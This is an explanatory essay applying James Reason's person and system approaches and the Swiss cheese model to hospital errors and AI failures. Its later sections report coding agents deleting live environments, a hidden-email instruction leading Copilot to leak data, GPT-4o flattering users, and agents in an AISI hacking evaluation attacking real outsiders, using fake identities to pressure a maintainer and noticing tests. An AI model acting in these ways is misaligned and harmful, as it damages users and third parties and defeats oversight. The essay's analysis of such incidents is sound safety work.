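# James Reason's person and system approaches to error, applied to AI failures

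## What did James Reason argue in 2000, and on what evidence?

James Reason was a British psychologist who studied human error, first in everyday life and later in industrial accidents. His three-page article *Human error: models and management*, published in the medical journal *BMJ* in March 2000, contrasts two ways of responding to a mishap. The first is to find the person who erred and try to correct or punish them. The second is to look for the conditions that made the error likely and the safeguards that should have caught it. Reason was writing for doctors, nurses and hospital managers, but people in many other fields have adopted the distinction and the picture that illustrates it, the Swiss cheese model. They include artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers, who draw on this tradition to explain why AI systems do harm and what should change afterwards.

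### The two approaches

Reason calls the older and more common response to error the person approach. It focuses on the unsafe acts of people at the sharp end, meaning those who act last before the harm, such as nurses, surgeons and pharmacists. According to Reason, its followers trace those acts to faults in the person, such as forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness. They therefore put up posters that play on fear, write more procedures, retrain people, discipline them, threaten them with lawsuits and shame them by name.

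The system approach assumes that people will make errors even in the best organisations. On this view, an error is mostly the result of an earlier cause, such as a badly designed workplace or a management decision. Nobody can make people infallible, but Reason holds that "we can change the conditions under which humans work". He also calls for building and repairing defences, his word for any barrier meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. After an accident, learning how and why the defences failed matters much more than who blundered. He still includes the individual as a target of improvement, alongside the team, the task, the workplace and the institution.

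Reason gives four explanations for why the person approach survives, none of which bears on whether it prevents accidents. Blaming a person is more emotionally satisfying than blaming an institution. People seem free to choose between safe and unsafe conduct, so when something goes wrong, it seems obvious that somebody chose badly. Managers benefit when an unsafe act appears unrelated to the organisation. Individual blame is also more convenient legally, at least in Britain.

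### Three arguments against blame

Much of Reason's case rests on reporting. An organisation can identify the situations that repeatedly lead to errors only if staff report their mishaps and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), and people who expect punishment have good reason to keep quiet. Reason therefore wants a just culture, in which people share an understanding of which acts are blameless and which deserve blame, so that they trust the reporting system. He accepts that some unsafe acts are egregious, though he gives no rule for identifying them. He says the complete absence of such reporting in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster.

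He also says that the best people often make the worst mistakes. If so, an organisation can't eliminate errors by removing the people who make them.

Reason's remaining argument is that mishaps fall into patterns. The same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, so a manager who replaces a nurse without changing the circumstances should expect the next nurse to make the same error. Reason gives no example of this in the article, but *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) retells one from the Second World War. Crews of the B-17 bomber kept crashing on landing. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical, sat side by side and were used one after the other at the busiest moment of the flight. Pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis attached a small rubber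 wheel to one control and a wedge to the other, and the errors virtually disappeared. A 1947 study found that practically all American military pilots, whatever their skill or experience, sometimes confused or misused cockpit controls. Retraining or dismissing the pilots who crashed would have left other pilots with the same confusing switches.

### The Swiss cheese model

Any hazardous technology has several layers of defence. Some are technical, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, while others depend on procedures or on people, such as anaesthetists and control-room operators. Every layer has weaknesses, and Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, except that their holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. Harm comes when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

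The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation of procedure. Its effect is direct and usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, builders, procedure writers or managers created earlier, sometimes through a decision that was reasonable at the time. It can make errors more likely, as understaffing, fatigue and time pressure do, or leave a lasting hole in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. Latent conditions can lie dormant for years. Reason thinks they are the better target, because safety staff can find and fix them before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. He compares active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed, and argues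 that draining the swamp is better than swatting mosquitoes one by one.

Reason uses Chernobyl as an example. The operators triggered the explosion by breaking plant procedures and switching off one safety system after another. Reason says they were wrong to do this, but he criticises investigators who stop there because, he argues, nearly every such act has earlier causes that extend up through the organisation. However, the only earlier cause of Chernobyl he names in the article is the lack of a reporting culture.

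An invented example shows why a shared latent condition can matter more than any single lapse. Suppose three people check every prescription, one after another, and each misses 1 error in 10. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the errors get past all three, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the ward is short of staff 5% of the time, and that on those shifts every checker misses half of the errors. Each checker's average miss rate rises only from 10% to 12%, which a manager who reviews the checkers one at a time would barely notice. But the share of errors that get through is now

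0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.5³ = 0.0072,

or about 7 in 1,000. Nearly nine-tenths of those slip through on the short-staffed shifts. The usual remedies do not help as much as one might expect:

| Arrangement | Errors that reach patients, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three checks, ward always fully staffed | 1.0 |
| Three checks, short-staffed 5% of the time | 7.2 |
| The same, after retraining halves the miss rate on normal shifts | 6.4 |
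| The same without retraining, but with a fourth check of the same kind | 3.2 |

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) gives an example from cancer clinics. A second physicist may check each radiotherapy plan, but in an overly busy department both physicists are under the same time pressure and may miss the same item.

Reason illustrates the system approach with other researchers' studies of high reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with unusually few accidents. The studies covered US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. Staff in these organisations expect errors, rehearse failures and treat a small fault as a sign of a wider one. They also regard human variability as a safeguard, because people notice trouble and adjust to it. In an emergency, control passes from the hierarchy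 to the experts on the spot.

### How good is the evidence?

The article is an essay with no new data. Its one statistic is that some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, which Reason takes from a four-page 1997 piece by Marx. He does not say how many lapses this covers, who judged them or by what standard. He extends the figure from aircraft maintenance to medicine on the grounds that both are hands-on work. The research on high reliability organisations is suggestive, but it covered successful organisations. Without a comparison group of organisations that had the same habits and failed anyway, nobody can tell how much the habits contributed to success.

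In late 1999 the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* condemned the culture of blame, and Britain's Department of Health soon backed the system approach as well. If the approach works, patients should have come to less harm in the years that followed. Hospital records provide a rough outside test of whether they did.

The early results were discouraging. In *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (2010), Landrigan, Parry and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007. According to NEJM Clinician, they chose the state because they considered its hospitals leaders in patient safety. Reviewers found 25.1 harms per 100 admissions and no significant change in the overall rate. Outside reviewers' counts of preventable harms fell by about 8% a year, which just missed statistical significance.

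More recent figures are still high. Bates and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and judged a little under a quarter of the events preventable. A famous Harvard study had reported 3.7% three decades earlier, but it used narrower criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare. It is safer to compare two figures from the inspector general of the US health department, who found harm in 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme, in October 2008 (ACP Hospitalist, *One quarter of hospitalized Medicare patients experienced harm*, 2022). Ten years later the figure was 25%, about half of which was temporary harm (AHRQ PSNet, *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, 2022).

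By contrast, one large federal study suggests that hospital care became safer. It tracked 21 kinds of adverse event in nearly 245,000 patients from 2010 to 2019. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Hospital care was getting safer before pandemic hit, study shows*, reports that the rate of these events fell by 31% to 39% for patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery. The rate for all other patients stayed flat, but it fell by about 3% a year after statistical adjustment, according to a summary by AmSECT, a professional society for heart-lung machine specialists.

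Overall harm has barely changed, while some specific harms have become rarer. Shojania and Thomas, in *Trends in adverse events over time* (2013), explain why the overall rate is a poor test of the system approach. Hospitals endorsed the approach but had few proven interventions and did not adopt even those widely, so a flat trend may show only that little had changed on the wards. The overall rate also combines infections, falls, late diagnoses and drug reactions, so a measure that prevents one of them hardly changes the total. In the Netherlands, the rate of adverse events rose from 4.1% in 2004 to 6.2% in 2008 while the preventable rate held steady, and Shojania and Thomas suspect that staff had begun to record more. Medicare patients also have more illnesses at once than they used to, and there is no matched group of hospitals that kept to the person approach to compare against.

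The evidence for the movement's best-known success is weaker than it looks. A programme to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters combined a checklist with changes in teamwork, and the mean rate in 103 intensive care units fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. But the programme had no control group, and Shojania and Thomas cite a later attempt to repeat it in which the control units improved about as much. They do consider one trial's result robust, in which intensive teamwork training cut deaths after surgery. The hospital record is therefore evidence against the hope that official support for the system approach would soon make patients safe. We can't tell from it whether repairing conditions prevents more harm than blaming people does, and the B-17 is better evidence on that question than any national trend.

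### The critics of the model

The Swiss cheese model has drawn more criticism than the two approaches. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the study of industrial disasters to AI, lists the model among older ideas that safety science has moved past because it assumes that failure is random. But Reason wrote that mishaps are "far from being random". The criticism fits his diagram better than his text. Holes that drift about and happen to line up suggest chance, and the *BMJ* diagram does not mark which holes are latent conditions, as Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) observe in *Good and bad reasons*, their history of the model. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of the slices together, as in the first step of the prescription example, assumes that the slices fail independently, which is wrong because of latent conditions.

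Kroll and colleagues make the stronger point that an accident can happen when every component works as its designers specified, because the danger lies in how the parts interact. It is then hard to say where the hole is. Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, add that Reason's diagram shows every departure from procedure as a defect. After losing both engines in 2009, the crew of US Airways Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River. The control tower had suggested returning to the airport, which would have killed everyone on board. Reason's article praises this sort of improvisation, but his diagram cannot represent it. A defender of the model can always call a dangerous interaction a missing barrier after the accident, but that makes the model useless for predicting such accidents.

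Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed a rival theory of accidents, has called the Swiss cheese model a new version of the 1930s domino theory, in which each event topples the next. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies convincingly that a falling domino is sufficient to topple its neighbour, whereas a hole in one slice is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next defence will normally still hold. To the objection that investigators see the holes only in hindsight, he replies that hindsight is a bias when assigning blame but an advantage when trying to prevent the next accident. He concedes in a footnote that real barriers are often not fully independent.

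Critics also say the model is too vague to guide anyone. In a survey of health professionals who said they were comfortable with it, only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that its looseness lets people from different professions discuss an accident together. Reason granted in 2006 that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. So investigators can use it to decide where to look, but it is not evidence that the system approach works.

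### Reason's own reservations

Even before the *BMJ* article, Reason wrote in a 1997 book, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. Other safety specialists later warned that investigations in his name could turn into a witch-hunt for managers when the main cause was an ordinary human error. Bracco and Ivaldi argue that some causes are too general to act on. For example, one can trace Chernobyl to the political and economic collapse of the Soviet Union, which no plant manager can repair.

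In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, Reason still judges the system approach a vast improvement on blame, but he observes that nurses and junior doctors have little chance to change the system and need something to help them in the meantime. The death of an 18-year-old patient prompted this concern. Two junior doctors had injected the patient's spine with vincristine, a cancer drug that is safe only in a vein. The hospital had many safeguards against this error, and they failed at many levels. There were also warning signs on the spot. The supervising doctor was three days into the post and not yet supposed to be doing clinical work, no senior colleague was nearby, and the patient had turned up unscheduled. Reason proposed teaching staff to rate their own state, the surroundings and the task, each from 1 to 3, and to be very wary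 as the total approaches 9.

Reason also saw a drawback in staff working around problems. He cited a study of 26 nurses who handled 93% of the obstacles in their work with a quick local fix that left the underlying fault in place. The patients got their care, but the people who could have repaired the faults never heard about them.

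## When people are blamed for an AI failure, what is left out?

Some writers on AI cite Reason's *BMJ* article, while others take the same ideas from his books or from other accident researchers. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, cite the article and summarise its two approaches and the Swiss cheese model. But they study human error in places such as nuclear plants, and they treat AI mainly as a tool for reducing it, for instance by detecting fatigue. They do not try to explain AI failures.

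*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) tries to explain an AI failure, the fatal crash of a self-driving car. It cites Reason's books of 1990 and 1997 and a different paper from 2000, but not the *BMJ* article, though it shares that article's picture of fallible layers of defence. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on the sociologists Charles Perrow and Diane Vaughan to explain why the nearest human so often takes the blame when an automated system fails.

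### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up protecting the technology in the same way, even if nobody plans it. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation stays intact.

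One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps sending cooling water to the reactor, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full, so they thought too much water was flowing in. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running.

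The person approach also helps to sell automation before anything goes wrong. Macrae observes that companies have justified rapid deployment by claiming that their systems reduce risk because they remove fallible humans. Xiao and colleagues quote a much-repeated American figure attributing 94% of road crashes to driver error. However, automation often changes a person's job rather than removing the person, who may now have to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People do that job badly over long periods, and it puts them at the sharp end when the machine does fail.

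### The Uber death in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian. A safety driver sat alone at the wheel, responsible for monitoring the car and taking over in an emergency.

In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

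There was real evidence against the driver. According to Macrae's summary of the investigation, she looked down and away from the road for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone was streaming a television show. Federal investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But they also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The other factors they listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

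The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each change erased the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency, but a built-in delay held back any emergency action for one second in case of a false alarm. The driver heard no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. By then the software would not brake hard, because its designers had assumed that the driver would intervene once a crash was imminent. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

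If the car had started braking hard 1.2 seconds before the crash, without the delay, it would have hit Herzberg at about 20 miles per hour instead of 39. This assumes that the brakes needed 0.3 seconds to take effect and then slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared.

Several of these features had a sensible purpose, such as avoiding needless emergency stops. The danger came from how they combined, and Kroll and colleagues think the Swiss cheese model handles this kind of accident badly. The designers relied on the driver as the last defence but chose not to give her the warning she needed.

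Macrae sorts the sources of risk into five classes, using 48 public reports on the crash:

- Structural risks come from the way parts of the system interact, as when one software failure sets off the next.
- Organisational risks come from how people arrange and supervise the work. Uber had no safety management system and no dedicated safety manager. Five months before the crash it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it had no routine way of checking whether the remaining one was paying attention.
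- Technological risks come from what the machine can and cannot do, including the limits on emergency braking.
- Epistemic risks come from what people know about the system and what they remain ignorant of.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and habits. Reports that drivers felt pressed to cover as many miles as possible would seem to belong here.

Macrae calls his framework provisional, and it rests on one crash and partly on press reports with unnamed sources. Still, his facts are enough to show what was left out when Arizona, whose own oversight the investigators had criticised, prosecuted only the driver. Another driver in the same job would also have sat alone for shifts of about eight hours, watching the car go round a circuit that Uber's fleet had already driven some 50,000 times. Not every driver would have streamed a television show, but many would have let their attention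 drift without Uber knowing.

### "User error" at Amazon

Software engineers face a similar problem with coding agents, AI programs that write code and carry out changes on live systems. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website. A small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to delete the live site, including years of course data, which he later recovered. Grigorev blamed himself for relying on the agent too much. But he was describing a missing defence, since he had let the agent plan and carry out the changes without the checks that should have stopped a deletion. He was both the person at the sharp end, using the agent, and the manager who had removed the checks. In a large company those are usually different people, so it matters which of them is blamed.

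In December 2025 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had trouble with Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. It followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make. According to Engadget's summary of the report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the software ran. Amazon said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI. It called the event extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

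A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that somebody has to configure beforehand, so what Amazon called user error looks more like what Reason calls a latent condition. Amazon has not said publicly who configured the role, or whether the engineer knew how much it allowed. If the engineer did not know, "user error" leaves out that they were unaware of a hazard already in the system.

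Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports other details from Amazon employees, who said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them and that the engineers did not need the usual approval from a second person. The table sorts the facts and shows how certain each one is.

| Type | Fact | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Active failure | Engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without stepping in | Employees say so; Amazon says only "user error" |
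| Active failure | Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | The newspaper's sources say so; Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied it |
| Latent condition | The engineer's role had overly broad permissions | Amazon acknowledges it |
| Latent condition | AI tools had the same permissions as their users | Employees say so |
| Latent condition | Managers set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool and tracked adoption | The newspaper reports it; nobody has shown that it contributed |
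| Defence | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Amazon says so, but has not explained why this did not prevent the disruption |
| Defence | A second person approves changes | Employees say the engineers did not need it; Amazon later made peer review mandatory |

Whatever Amazon called the cause, it responded by changing the system. It made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. If one engineer's carelessness had fully explained the failure, Amazon could have retrained that engineer and left the rules alone. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

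The number of outages is also in dispute. Employees told the *Financial Times* that AI tools had been involved in at least two. According to Techzine, Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its published statement, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These accounts could all be true if the second incident affected only internal systems, but outsiders can't check.

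Weak review of AI-written code is common elsewhere. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project. The firm behind the survey sells a code-checking tool, so it has an interest in the result. But if the figures are even roughly right, too many people skip the check for any one person's character to be a good explanation, as with confusing the two switches in the B-17. One analyst quoted by TechTarget blames pressure to deliver faster. In November 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. That may ease the pressure, but it does not show that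 the usage goal helped cause the December disruption.

### Does blaming developers count as a system explanation?

Two cases can't show how often AI failures at work are caused by the system's design rather than by the person using it. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to identify the 286 that happened at work. The model then matched incidents to a list of job tasks, such as researching case law, which left 214.

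Separately, 202 workers and 197 developers had rated what kind of AI they would want for each task, on 12 pairs of opposite traits such as fast or explainable, and imaginative or practical. For each incident, the researchers used the language model to assess from the news coverage whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want. They also used it to assess whether the incident would still have happened with the opposite trait. If not, they counted the mismatch as a cause. They found such a mismatch in 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%).

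The researchers then asked how often developers shared responsibility. Because one incident can involve several tasks, they counted each appearance of a task separately, which gave 378 appearances with a mismatch. They attributed a mismatch to developers when the surveyed developers had preferred the trait that workers did not want. They reported that this was the case in 73.6% of those appearances, but their published counts, 293 out of 378, give 77.5%. Both figures are shares of task appearances, so they do not mean that developers caused three-quarters of the incidents.

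The 83% figure calls for considerable caution because a single mismatch on any of 12 traits, in any of an incident's tasks, is enough to count. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of cases, was an AI that gave "basic" answers when workers wanted "precise" ones. But nearly any wrong answer is imprecise, and a right answer would have prevented nearly any incident caused by a wrong one. When a legal tool invents court cases, calling it too imaginative describes the failure without explaining it. The researchers found that the model's judgments closely matched their own, but for two of the three steps they had revised the instructions after seeing its mistakes on 100 sample incidents, then measured the improvement on the same 100. They acknowledge that news reports over-represent newsworthy and American harms, and that their method cannot firmly establish causes.

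The attribution to developers is weaker still, because the researchers infer what the developers of the failed systems intended from a survey of developers who did not build them. They describe developers as "at fault", which sounds like the person approach applied one level up, much like the witch-hunts for managers that safety specialists feared.

The researchers' own data suggest a better reading. If developers in general prefer speed where workers want an explanation, replacing one developer with another will change little. In their discussion, the researchers also trace developers' choices to training, company priorities and economic pressure, and propose that workers take part in design from the start. One of their cases is Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers, which dismissed people largely on punctuality figures and could not allow for traffic or bad weather. An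 engineer told a reporter that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage", which is evidence of what the company valued. An explanation that names developers is a system explanation if it also covers why they designed the product that way and what would lead the next team to design it differently.

### Can system talk excuse too much?

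If every act has earlier causes, a reckless person can always blame the conditions, and a company can say that "the system" failed without anyone in charge having to answer for it. Amazon's account of some later outages shows how convenient such language can be for a company. In March 2026 its shopping site failed several times in a week, and one failure blocked checkout for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that "our systems allowed" a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

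This is a system explanation, and quite a good one, since an outdated wiki is a latent condition that somebody can fix. But it covers only one event. Nolan reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that, according to CNBC, the reference disappeared before the meeting about the outages. Amazon says the incidents were separate and unrelated. If there was a trend, explaining each outage on its own would hide the kind of pattern Reason wanted organisations to look for.

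The best-known medical version of the objection came from two leading doctors in the patient safety movement, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, who published *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009. Their main example was hand washing, which many hospital staff still skipped years after everyone had accepted that it prevents infections. They argued that hospitals should penalise doctors who persistently ignore such a rule, for example by briefly suspending their right to treat patients, but only if the rule has good evidence behind it, staff know it, the hospital has made it easy to follow, and a fair audit is in place.

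Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Thomas Hugh, a surgeon, objected in a letter to the journal in 2010. In his book *Just Culture*, Dekker argues more broadly that people draw the line between an honest error and an offence, rather than finding it in the act itself. Whoever draws it usually has more power than the person being judged, and often already knows how badly things turned out. He also argues that people can be accountable by giving a full account of what happened and helping to repair the damage, and that punishment discourages this.

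Dekker is right about who draws the line between acceptable and culpable acts, but organisations still have to draw it. In his 1997 book, Reason proposed asking whether the person intended harm, was under the influence of drugs or alcohol, or knowingly broke a rule that was workable and easy to understand, and whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. David Marx, whose maintenance figure Reason used in the *BMJ*, recommends support for ordinary error, coaching for risky habits, and discipline for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk.

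These tests give a mixed result for the Uber driver. Many colleagues would have lost concentration on that circuit, so drifting attention alone looks like a poor reason to punish her. Streaming a show while responsible for a test car on a public road is much harder to excuse. But Uber would not have met the conditions set by Wachter and Pronovost, who want more individual accountability, because it had no routine check on whether its drivers were watching the road. Even by their standard, Uber needed to do more before it could fairly blame her alone.

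Holding the company liable fits Reason's view, because it removes some of the advantage managers gain from blaming an individual and puts the cost on those who can change staffing, permissions and design. Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 works roughly this way. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and the conduct of senior managers must be a substantial part of the breach. A prosecutor therefore has to examine much the same facts as an accident investigator. But a company that expects to pay for every fault it discloses can have the same reason to keep quiet as a nurse who expects to lose her job for reporting a mistake.

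## Does the distinction hold when the AI model itself acts?

Reason's arguments against blame depend on facts about people. Staff who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and a replacement nurse has much the same memory and attention as the nurse before her. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, has no job to lose, and its developer can change how it behaves. So when an agent is at the sharp end, "the AI did it" might be an excuse, but it might also be a useful finding, which "the nurse did it" seldom is.

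### Blaming the AI

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that blaming an AI system can shield the engineers, executives and institutions whose decisions shaped it. Blaming a nurse shields hospital managers in the same way. They argue that an AI system cannot be responsible because it lacks the capacity for intention, moral understanding and repair. If investigators look no further than the AI system, nobody is held responsible for the harm.

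Their main case does not quite show this. Families of dead patients are suing the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny care that physicians had approved. They say the insurer knew that 90% of the denials were wrong and counted on few patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. So the company pointed to people rather than the software, as Amazon did over the Kiro disruption. Both cases look more like Elish's moral crumple zone than like a company blaming a machine.

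Killoran and Park also think that blame is informative. In their view, complaints about not knowing how a system works indicate a lack of transparency, complaints that it overruled people indicate a loss of human authority, and complaints that it is unethical or dangerous indicate a breach of shared norms. Their opinion article doesn't test whether sorting complaints this way helps anyone find causes, and a complaint such as "the system just did it" fits a software fault, a bad purchase or a missing check equally well.

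### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a way to get from "the AI did it" to the causes. They draw on accident research in other industries, including an aviation scheme whose designers built it on Reason's work. They sort causes into three kinds:

- System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.
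- Contextual factors come from the particular use: the task, the tools and the information available. A customer service agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may give generic advice when a limit on database requests locks it out.
- Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. A coding assistant asked to add subscription payments may miss the fact that subscriptions recur, and so write no code for repeat billing.

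"Cognitive" here describes behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm, but Ezell and colleagues hold that they arise from system and contextual factors. In Reason's terms, a cognitive error is roughly an active failure, and many of those factors are latent conditions.

To tell the three apart, investigators need records that the public rarely sees. Activity logs show the agent's instructions, the outside information it received, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation shows what the developer recently changed, and access to the same version of the model lets investigators rerun the event. Information about tools shows what the agent could do and what errors it encountered. In one case, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose confidential data.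 The public notices don't show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as untrusted or recognised them and complied anyway, two faults that probably need different repairs.

### The AISI incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

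AISI lists four contributing factors:

- The agent pursued its goal persistently.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt indicated that no solution existed within the rules.
- Internet access was open, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.
- Nobody had specifically told the agent to stay off outside systems or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

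AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, which is common practice when measuring what a model can do at most.

Three of these factors are conditions that people created, while the persistence came from the model. AISI says the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened. In some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

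The defences that held were mostly people. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI adds that no agent tried to break out into its other internal systems, but the agents' behaviour does not count as a defence. It admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

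Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The runs were not independent, so the gap may not come only from differences between the models. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts, and later agents found and used them.

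### The same scenarios, different models

AISI's October follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides a better comparison. The researchers put eight models through the same 100 fully simulated scenarios. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did.

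| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
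| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The right-hand column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected or met obstacles, so it might do worse where the obstacles are lower. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because three-quarters of its runs hit a length limit before the test ended.

Newer models did not always behave better. The main finding of AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is that GPT-6 Astra went out of bounds more often than its two predecessors. But in 89% of runs it also stated, correctly, that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its behaviour on a real network might differ. The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They often noted that they might be in a test of their conduct, whereas Mythos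 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from a real improvement.

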